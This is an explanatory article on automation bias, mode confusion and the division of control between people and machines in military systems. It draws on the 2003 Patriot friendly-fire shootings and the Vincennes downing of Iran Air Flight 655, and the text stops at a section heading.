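# Automation Bias and Mode Confusion in Military Human-Machine Teams, and How Dividing Control Is Meant to Reduce Them

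## Automation bias, mode confusion and control allocation explained

Automation bias and mode confusion are errors people make when they supervise machines. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants, instead of checking it. A mode is a setting that determines what a system does by itself and what its controls do. Mode confusion is a false belief about which mode the system is in, or who controls it, that leads someone to act wrongly or fail to act. Researchers developed both ideas mainly in aviation, medicine and industrial process control. Both matter to armed forces because military operators increasingly supervise machines that find, rank and sometimes attack targets, and misjudging such a machine can get the wrong people killed.

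The usual remedy is control allocation (engineers call it function allocation), the division of functions, authority and responsibility between people and machines. Designers and commanders decide in advance which tasks go to the person and which to the machine, aiming to keep attacks lawful.

Armed forces often loosely call the result a human-machine team. Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024), in *What, Why and When*, a study for the Swiss defence ministry's technology arm, point out that the British Ministry of Defence's description of teaming would cover one person flying a drone with image-recognition software. They would reserve the term for partners that share an understanding of the situation, communicate in both directions and pass tasks back and forth as needed. They place Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis programme, below that standard, somewhere between a tool and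 a collaborator. Most operators of such systems are better described as exercising supervisory control, which means that they set goals for an automated system, monitor it and intervene when needed. Teaming in the stricter sense also complicates control allocation, because the more freely tasks pass between partners, the harder it is for the person to know who holds which task at a given moment.

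### The errors, with examples from a car

Automation bias takes two forms. An omission error is a failure to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a driver changes lane without looking over her shoulder because the warning light in her mirror is off, and hits a motorcycle that the sensor missed. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice, as when a driver turns into a one-way street because the satnav directed him there. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject machine advice that is better than the alternative. For example, a driver who was once sent down a farm track by his satnav now ignores it and sits in traffic that it would have helped him avoid. An example of mode confusion is a driver who brakes too late because he believes his cruise control will slow for the car ahead, when he has actually set the simpler mode that only holds a speed.

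Much of the research literature uses a definition of automation bias by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people treat automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, they rely on the machine's output instead of looking for themselves. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes this definition. The medical experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* showed both forms of the bias. Correct computer advice cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%, partly because participants missed errors that the software did not flag and partly because they followed false alerts.

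Heavy reliance on automation can be appropriate. During a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's attitude more safely than they could and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, uses the case to show that direct control is sometimes undesirable. Reliance becomes an error when it exceeds the machine's competence. The aim is calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. This is hard to achieve in war because an enemy tries to create situations unlike the ones in which engineers tested the system.

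Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measure automation bias and algorithm aversion separately in *What is Human in Judgment*, a survey experiment with cadets at the US Military Academy. They reason that someone cannot overtrust a system and be averse to it at the same time, but that someone without automation bias may not be averse either and may use the system as intended. They also warn against treating aversion as harmless.

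The older terms "misuse" and "disuse" describe many of the same problems. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined misuse as overreliance on automation that leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions, and disuse as the neglect of automation that could help. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation.

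According to Parasuraman and Riley, disuse commonly begins with false alarms, which often multiply because designers forget how rare the thing they want to detect is. Suppose, for illustration, that one aircraft in a thousand near an air-defence site is hostile, and that a warning system flags 99% of hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 1,000 aircraft, it will flag the hostile one and about ten harmless ones. A crew that finds ten in eleven alarms to be false will soon discount them, while a crew that takes "99% accurate" to mean that any flagged aircraft is almost certainly hostile will trust them too much. To calibrate its trust, a crew needs to know how many of the aircraft around it are likely to be hostile as well as how accurate the system is.

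Parasuraman and Riley also define abuse, in which designers and managers automate functions without due regard for how people will perform afterwards, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the automation. They argue that abuse promotes misuse and disuse by operators.

According to *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, mode confusion requires both a user who loses track of the current setting and a system that interprets the same input differently from one setting to another. It differs from automation bias, in which a person knows that the machine is doing the job but overestimates how well, because a person in mode confusion may judge the machine's competence correctly and still be wrong about whether it is doing the job at all. In a real accident the two can be hard to separate, since people who trust a system have less reason to look at the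 display that shows its mode.

### Why supervision produces them

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) observed that a designer who thinks operators unreliable will automate whatever he can and leave them the tasks he cannot work out how to automate. The operator must then watch the machine and take over when it fails, and both jobs get harder as the machine improves.

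Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. A plant can add an alarm, but someone must then notice if it stops working. Managers sometimes require operators to keep a written log so that they look at the readings, but she remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a study that developed a questionnaire on complacency (monitoring too seldom, which leads to failures), reports that it is more likely with highly reliable systems and affects experts as well as novices. So although more reliable automation makes fewer errors, its supervisor is more likely to miss each one. In one experiment the study reviews, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable,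 but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

Physical skills and knowledge both fade without use, so an operator who has spent months monitoring may handle the process like a beginner. He also has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge also described a running memory, the operator's sense of what the process has been doing and what it will do next, which takes time to build. Operators in manually controlled plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire it. An operator who must take over in seconds has to act without it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. Some operators evidently felt the loss of practice. At one plant she knew of, the night shift switched the process back to manual unless management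 was present.

The concern has carried over to current AI. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* adds a mechanism that Bainbridge could not have encountered, in which a language model's fluent and coherent recommendation reduces the effort a person puts into thinking of an alternative.

Divided attention and time pressure make these problems worse, though people sometimes rely on the machine less when they are busy. Bainbridge quotes an experimenter who saw operators leave most of the work to the computer under light loads, but step in and override it far more often under heavy loads. Workload can evidently push people towards either relying on the machine too much or overriding it too often, so an allocation that suits a quiet watch may fail during an attack.

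Her strongest criticism is that organisations install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, weighing more factors more quickly, and then ask a person to verify those decisions as they come. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. At best the person can judge whether an output looks acceptable. If the person must check the details, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed that a human can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. Rickli and colleagues list faster operations among the main reasons armed forces want autonomy, so slowing the computer down would undermine one of the reasons for buying it.

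Mode confusion stems specifically from hidden states and shifting controls. Sarter and Woods analyzed these causes in airliners in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), and published the analysis in 1995 as *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode*. Earlier research on mode errors had dealt with devices like word processors, which do nothing until the user acts. A modern flight management system, the computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed path from takeoff to landing, also changes mode by itself. It may do so when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude, for example, or when the system acts to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe configuration. A pilot can therefore make a mode error by doing nothing as well as by pressing the wrong button. To avoid this, pilots need mode awareness, the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate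 what it will do next.

Sarter and Woods's account of an airliner crash at Bangalore shows how these factors combine. A pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the one entered before. This proximity had put the automation into a capture phase, in which selecting a lower altitude activated a mode called OPEN DESCENT. The engines went to idle, and the automation held the chosen speed by descending, ignoring the altitude limits programmed earlier. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know how close he was to the earlier altitude, so he neither expected a mode change nor watched for one. The crew discovered the change ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

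Displays also contributed to mode confusion. In one cockpit, the same window showed either a rate of descent or an angle of descent, depending on the mode, so 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees looked almost alike. Bainbridge had already noticed a related problem in process plants, where automatic control can compensate for a developing fault and so hide it until it can no longer be controlled.

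Sarter and Woods also tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator. During an aborted takeoff, 65% did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling thrust, and so did not disconnect it. Only four of the 20 managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of those four said that he was following procedure and had not understood what the system was doing. Some pilots could describe the active modes correctly in the debriefing but had not applied that knowledge during the simulation. The study shows that trained professionals can lose track of who controls an engine. It can't establish how often this happens on ordinary flights, because the sample was small, the simulator was a part-task one, and the researchers built the scenario to expose such gaps.

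Sarter and Woods proposed fewer and simpler modes, training that practises rare situations in context, and displays that show what the automation has done and will do. Because pilots' eyes are already busy, they suggested signalling mode changes by sound or touch. They acknowledged that researchers had barely begun the work needed to give practical advice. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for supervising drone fleets, still lists handovers of control among the most demanding events in supervisory work, prone to mode error and to a loss of engagement that slows the operator's intervention.

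### Stages, levels and the loop

The most widely used scheme for describing how work is divided between people and machines comes from Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who in 2000 split any task into four stages that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. In an air-defence battery, the radar gathers tracks, software classifies each track as an aircraft or a missile, a person or a machine chooses which track to engage, and a launcher fires. Each stage can be automated to a different degree, so a battery might fully automate the gathering and classification but leave the choice to an officer.

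They described the degree of automation with a ten-point scale that Sheridan had devised with William Verplank in the 1970s. The scale applies most naturally to deciding and acting. The right-hand column adds the terms used in military debates.

| Level | What the machine does | The person's place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts | No automation |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | In the loop |
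| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop (management by consent) |
| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop (management by exception) |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | On the loop only if the person can still stop it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Usually out of the loop |
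| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines | Usually out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Out of the loop |

With a human in the loop, the system does not act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the action or can stop it. In human-factors research, however, the "out-of-the-loop problem" is the loss of engagement described in *FleetScape*, which can affect even an operator whom the rules place in the loop.

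The military debate often refers to two kinds of system. A decision support system is software that advises a person, for example by proposing targets, but does not act on its advice. It sits at levels 2 to 4. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. A person may still be on the loop, meaning able to call it off.

Management by consent and management by exception differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Under consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for approval. An inattentive operator therefore causes no attack, and a wrongful attack requires a commission error, in which someone approves bad advice. Under exception, the machine acts unless a person objects in time, so a wrongful attack requires only an omission. By this reasoning, consent looks safer when the main danger is striking the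 wrong target, and exception looks safer when the main danger is failing to stop an incoming missile. Sarter and Woods discussed consent as an aid to mode awareness, since nobody could change the system's settings unnoticed, but noted that requiring people to agree to every input seems counterproductive if automation exists to relieve them of work. Experiments have since compared the two schemes with human operators.

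The labels have critics. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex plants, accept that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Kahn makes a related criticism of policy, arguing that a human in the loop gives a false sense of security because a person's presence does not by itself reduce the risk and can increase the load on someone already under stress. A label or a number on the scale specifies who makes the final decision, but not whether that person has ten seconds or ten minutes to make it, or whether the screen shows the evidence or only the conclusion.

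Staying on the loop also requires a working link to the weapon. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a proposal for military robots, objects that constant observation and the ability to intervene immediately give an enemy more to attack, for instance by electronic warfare. It would instead delegate local control to the machine within certified limits on its behaviour, which moves the person's decisions to before the mission starts.

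### The claim for dividing control

A clear allocation of control is meant to reduce mode confusion by making it plain who controls what, and to reduce automation bias by giving the person a real task, with the time and information to do it.

Bainbridge's paper gives some support to each part. On the first, she cites research showing that a person must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, because otherwise the same problems arise as in human teams with no clear allocation of responsibility. On the second, she notes that operators who control a process by hand will notice abnormal behaviour in the variables they use for that work, though they may miss it in others, because people look at information they have a use for. She also says that the traditional method of allocation, which gives the person and the computer the tasks each does best, is not enough because it ignores how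 the two work together and how the person keeps his skills and motivation.

In war the allocation must also leave someone able to apply international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, including whom and what may be attacked. Three of its rules matter most for targeting:

- Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and other military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
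- Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions in attack require those who plan or carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to minimise civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

States are still arguing in Geneva over how much of this a machine may do. On any reading, though, the rules call for judgments that take time and information, and automation bias leads people to skip both.

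A clear allocation of control does not guarantee that the human has meaningful work. An officer may approve every target, with everyone aware of this arrangement, and still have nothing real to do because the proposals arrive faster than anyone could examine them. Adding a real task does not always help. Bainbridge reports a study in which performance was worse with computer aid than without, because the operator still made the decisions himself and checking the computer only added to his work.

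## The Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is a mobile air and missile defence system that the US Army first fielded in 1984. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three airmen aboard. The crew that shot down the Tornado believed a wrong classification of the aircraft and fired. In the F/A-18 case, according to the fullest account, an officer told a battery to ready its launchers without realising that the battery would then fire automatically.

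A battery's radar detects an object, and its computer classifies the object from its flight path and other characteristics. Two soldiers in a truck-mounted compartment watch the results on their screens and add what they know from elsewhere. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, called management by consent, an operator must approve firing. In automatic mode, called management by exception, the system fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, the operator can still abort a missile in flight. *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, adds that a crew can set the mode separately for each kind of threat.

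John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where aircraft share the sky with missiles and misidentification is much more likely, so the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. It began allowing it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to approve each step. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but the Army came away confident in the system and then reduced the training and experience of its crews. In 1992 he drafted a paper warning against reliance on the automatic mode, but it persuaded nobody.

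The automatic mode was poorly suited to the conditions of 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance and reported that the batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, though they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. In 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 Patriot units in the field, there were millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for something else, so even a very rare failure could kill someone.

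### The Tornado, 23 March

The Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 02:48 local time. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry, whose members had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses.

Investigators found that the aircraft's descent towards the base matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The screen showed such a missile heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

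The transponder had probably lost power without the cockpit instruments showing it. Ground crew had found it working before the engines started. The battery also lacked the codes for one of the two kinds of IFF signal in use. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery, and its crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The Ministry of Defence lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the causes, meaning this isolation rather than a weapon choosing its own target.

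*Army of None* adds that the officer in charge was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training, working with older equipment than she had trained on. She radioed other Patriot units to ask whether they saw the missile. None did, but their radars may not have been positioned to see it. Scharre's account differs from the RAF inquiry on two points. He gives the crew "seconds" to decide, and he thinks the battery could not have read the Tornado's IFF signal even if the transponder had worked. The inquiry found that the battery's equipment for the encrypted signal was working throughout, and that a reply from the Tornado would have prevented the engagement. The inquiry's account is safer to rely on because its members had the records.

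Neither source specifies the engagement mode, but both describe a crew that decided to launch, which would make this a commission error. If the battery had been in automatic mode against anti-radiation missiles, it would have been an omission error. The Navy had the reverse problem with its Aegis system in 1988, when, according to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification of an airliner.

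People usually read the Tornado shooting as automation bias, and the RAF inquiry contains good evidence for that reading. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training dealt with generic threats and did not focus on recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The crew did check, and found no sign of a friendly aircraft. Given what they knew, their decision is hard to call careless, and US investigators found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The excessive trust lay largely with the people who had prepared the system and its crews. Programmers had set classification criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, although the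 inquiry thought the criteria should have fitted the known Iraqi threat. Scharre reports that operational tests had already shown that the system could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. The Army neither corrected the fault nor told crews about it in training, so the lieutenant had no way to judge how far to trust the system.

Some of the eight contributory factors the RAF inquiry identified had nothing to do with trust. For example, the people who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were.

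### The F/A-18, 2 April

The day after the Tornado shooting, a US F-16 pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery south of Najaf, knocking out its radar without hurting the crew. *Army of None* describes two precautions the Army then ordered. Batteries were to use manual mode (Scharre's name for semi-automatic) against anti-radiation missiles, though they stayed in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. They were also to keep their launchers on standby, so they could track targets but could not fire until someone returned the launchers to operating status. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a "second look" before any engagement.

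Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back towards the carrier Kitty Hawk from a mission near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the official sequence of events from a US Central Command summary. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which also designated it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front detected it and concluded that it was heading for the battery and nearby troops. Each report made the operators more confident that they were tracking a missile.

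*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation for the Dallas television station CBS 11, reconstructed the next few seconds from unnamed Army sources. The forward battery's screen showed a ballistic missile with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at the battery's position. Seconds before the predicted impact, an officer at the command centre ordered the battery to bring its launchers to operating status. Two missiles launched automatically and destroyed White's aircraft.

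Scharre also says that the order to ready the launchers let a battery in automatic mode fire. According to Hawley, the battalion's tactical director said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the battery should prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten in the rush that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. According to Central Command's summary, as The Washington Post reported it, the command centre instead ordered the launch of two missiles. If that is literally right, people deliberately fired at something they had misidentified in the second shooting, as in the first.

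The evidence favours Scharre's account of how the missiles came to launch. Riggs's sources described the same sequence in early 2004, and Hawley was well placed to know, since his laboratory team spent months that year reading documents and interviewing people about the shootings. Scharre wrote the preface to *Patriot Wars*, so his agreement with Hawley is worth less as confirmation. Central Command's wording may be a simplification, since Hawley himself calls the order "tantamount to an order to engage". The evidence about the director's intention is weaker because it rests on Hawley's word. Investigators cannot settle the matter from recordings because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working.

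If Hawley is right, this was mode confusion in the strict sense. The same order would have been harmless with the batteries in manual mode, but in automatic mode it fired the missiles. Keeping the launchers on standby, a precaution introduced after the Tornado shooting, contributed to the confusion. Automatic mode had no visible effect during standby, so nothing reminded the battalion that it was still on. Commanders had added a step that looked like a human decision to fire, but in automatic mode the system could fire without one.

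Automation bias also played a part, since the officers believed in a missile that did not exist. Scharre excuses them, saying they could not have known and the problem was new. Riggs, who was embedded with this battalion before the invasion, saw evidence to the contrary. Its screens repeatedly showed false missile tracks in Kuwait, and on one occasion a contractor burst into the operations centre shouting at the crew not to shoot. Soldiers told the news team that they had come close to shooting down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but nobody told the units in Kuwait. The battalion therefore had reason to doubt its screens, although Riggs's sources said that this symbol looked unlike any earlier false track and that other batteries seemed to confirm it.

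Central Command concluded that operators had mistaken White's jet for a missile, but Hawley and Scharre say that nothing was at the position the radar showed. Patriot batteries were strung out along the road to Baghdad, and interference between their radars probably produced the track. The Patriot missiles flew to where the ground radar had sent them, switched on their own seekers, and detected White's aircraft nearby. If interference did produce the track, agreement between the batteries was poor evidence of a missile, because the radars that seemed to confirm the track may have helped to create it.

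About 100 miles to the south, another crew avoided the same mistake. The symbol for the second F/A-18 also changed to a ballistic missile on that battery's screens, and its officers had orders to launch. They held fire to examine the flight data, which would show whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, and did not launch. The forward battery had the same data, but it fired before anyone could look. Riggs again relies on unnamed sources for this account. If it is true, it is the best evidence from the episode that a person can overrule the system, and this crew did so because it had more time.

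An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed the recommendation to hindsight. Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Explanations for the shootings

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the chief of air defence artillery, asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate. In his email he described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and asked how to make the crews vigilant at the right moment.

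*Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley's article for Armed Forces Journal, describes the two causes his team identified. The first was "undisciplined automation", Hawley's term for what Parasuraman and Riley called "abuse". It had left the crews to monitor engagements and override the computer when it was wrong. The second was the crews' automation bias. Hawley's team was careful not to blame the crews too much, since they did what their training and commanders had taught them.

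An Army board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for rewarding rote drills over critical thinking. Hawley argues that such training leaves a crew, like the software, able to handle only situations that someone foresaw. He also criticises the automatic mode because it gave operators few chances to influence an engagement under way, so a crew that wanted the computer's speed had to accept most of its decisions too.

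He adds that the Pentagon's way of buying weapons leaves serious evaluation until the design is almost finished and hard to change. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, makes a similar argument. It uses the Patriot shootings as one of four cases in which procurement and software development contributed to an accident or helped to avoid one.

Hawley's warning is more credible because he wrote it in 1992, before the accidents. He reports that an investigator who later read the paper told him it had predicted everything. He admits, however, that his field is good at predicting what kinds of error will occur but poor at predicting when or how often.

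The Defense Science Board reached a compatible but wider conclusion. It judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since no Iraqi ballistic missile caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces, but identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. The first was the encrypted IFF system, which performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that an Army briefing months after the invasion had also called electronic identification unreliable. The second was that links between Patriot and other air defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". The third was a largely automatic way of operating, with crews trained to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles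 by more than 4,000 to one. The Board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

Equipment failures and failures of control played different parts in the two shootings. The RAF inquiry found that a working transponder would have saved the Tornado. According to Scharre, White's transponder was working and the Patriot showed his aircraft as an aircraft, but the battery fired at a separate track. Better identification equipment can protect aircraft only if the crew or the missile uses the identification.

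### What the Army changed, and whether it helped

The first changes, the wartime precautions, failed within days. After White's death the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units in the field, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless one of its controllers approved each engagement. Hawley observes that ballistic missiles usually arrive too quickly for such approval, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Patriot units launched no more missiles during the campaign, but there were also no more Iraqi ballistic missiles to engage. The campaign therefore never tested whether the restriction could prevent a wrong launch while still permitting a necessary one. A similar restriction was still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

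Crews also came to distrust the system. By Riggs's account, the day after White's death, the battery that had shot him down saw fifteen ballistic missiles on its screen at once while it was out of contact with the command centre. Its officers had authority to fire but no longer trusted the system enough to act. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft, so their distrust probably saved lives, but it could have been deadly in a real attack.

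The most relevant technical change was a control that the Army called Weapon Safe, which replaced the practice of leaving launchers on standby. When it is on, operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. Hawley's 2011 article calls it a step back from fully automated operation. It moves the decision from management by exception to management by consent, and separates readying the launchers from permission to fire. It should prevent a launch like the one that killed White, if Hawley and Scharre have the sequence right. It would not have saved the Tornado, because the operators who shot it down believed the classification and chose to fire. Hawley accepts that operators who had to approve every engagement could be overwhelmed when many missiles arrive at once, and that a high level of automation is right for such an attack.

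The Army also added oversight to the decisions that lead to a launch. It included incidents like those of 2003 in its training and began teaching operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army now accepts that the system is not always right. But he reports that the Army did not substantially lengthen training, and that its personnel system still moves soldiers on before they become proficient. His team tested a more demanding course, built around repeated practice under expert instructors, with soldiers from a serving Patriot unit and got good results. Units could then buy the training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley thought mattered more.

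The British recommended checking IFF with a control authority after every take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

There is little evidence on whether the Army's measures worked, and it does not favour them. In about 2010 the Pentagon's director of operational testing concluded from a trial of the latest version that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for. He was reporting his own observations and gave no counts, so they can't show whether such incidents had become rarer. Three F-15s were later lost to friendly fire in Kuwait,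 but New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* leaves open whether a Patriot battery or a Kuwaiti fighter shot them down, so the losses don't show whether the measures worked.

Hawley came to doubt the remedy. American air and missile defences had long operated under a requirement for "positive human control", which he says nobody ever clearly defined. In his experience, officials and developers would declare it satisfied even when it meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its mode, because the crew has no basis for disagreeing with it. He is also unsure what training would be adequate and concludes, much as Bainbridge did, that it may be unreasonable to ask anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

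On 2 April, one battery held its fire when its officers overruled both the symbol on the screen and an order to launch, which suggests that crews can sometimes resist automation bias. But these officers had the flight data in front of them and time to read it, unlike the crew closer to the front.

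## USS Vincennes and the firing modes of the Aegis system

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked the airliner accurately, and the crew gave the captain false information about it, but Aegis never identified it as an airliner. The ship's recordings therefore support only part of the usual account, in which the crew overrode a machine that was right, the reverse of the Patriot shootings. Kahn and colleagues give this account in their study of West Point cadets, where they use the shooting as their example of harmful algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output.

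### Seven minutes

Aegis combines a long-range radar, computers that track many aircraft at once, display screens and missile launchers. Vincennes was one of the first ships to carry it. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, and the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and the comments of the senior officers who reviewed them.

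Bandar Abbas airport served both airliners and warplanes, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. When Flight 655 took off at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late, Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes. One of the cruiser's guns then jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots so that the other could fire, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, the room where the crew operated the sensors and weapons.

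Aegis detected the aircraft at 47 nautical miles and tracked it automatically, but people did almost everything else. An operator labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy", following a written instruction. The identification supervisor announced that it was an F-14, and another operator typed that label onto the large screens. An officer coordinating air defence advised the captain, Will Rogers, who decided whether to fire. The regional commander agreed to an attack but told Vincennes to warn the aircraft first.

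The ship broadcast repeated warnings on the military and civilian distress frequencies and got no reply. Fogarty thought the pilot, busy with the climb and with two air traffic controllers, was probably not listening. Rogers had said he would fire at 20 miles, but held off because the aircraft was emitting no military radar signals. He gave the order when the plane was about ten miles away, roughly three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of a possible threat. Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet.

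Rogers focused on the gunboats for most of that time. He practised "command by negation", in which subordinates act unless the captain objects. This amounts to management by exception applied to people, and it made him depend heavily on what his air defence officer told him.

### What Aegis recorded and what the captain heard

Engineers at a Navy laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, read the ship's magnetic tapes, which had logged the radar and transponder data and the button presses of most console operators. Their results agree with what the crew of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, saw. The results are compared below with what the Vincennes crew told Rogers or reported after the attack.

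| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout; 12,950 feet at launch | Descending; 7,800 feet |
| Speed | 385 knots at launch | 445 knots |
| Position | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, about three miles from its centre | Off the airway's centreline and turning to attack |

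Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then, 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire, the tactical information coordinator, who relayed the air picture to the officers, began to report that it was descending. The coordinator's own console would have shown a steady climb.

Fogarty suggested that the coordinator may have called out only the range, which was falling, and that listeners may have mistaken the numbers for altitudes. Alternatively, the coordinator may have read the wrong figure from his display. Navy medical specialists proposed "scenario fulfilment", in which someone already convinced that a fighter is attacking unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner actually reached 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell into the sea. Some of the crew's testimony therefore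 mixed up what they saw before and after the attack.

The air defence officer passed on the operators' false altitude report without looking at the console in front of him, which showed the correct altitude. He testified that he "had no reason to doubt them."

His superiors disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was not hostile, and concluded that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the system's data. This cautious conclusion is the best official support for the view that the machine was right.

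### The transponder reading and the track number

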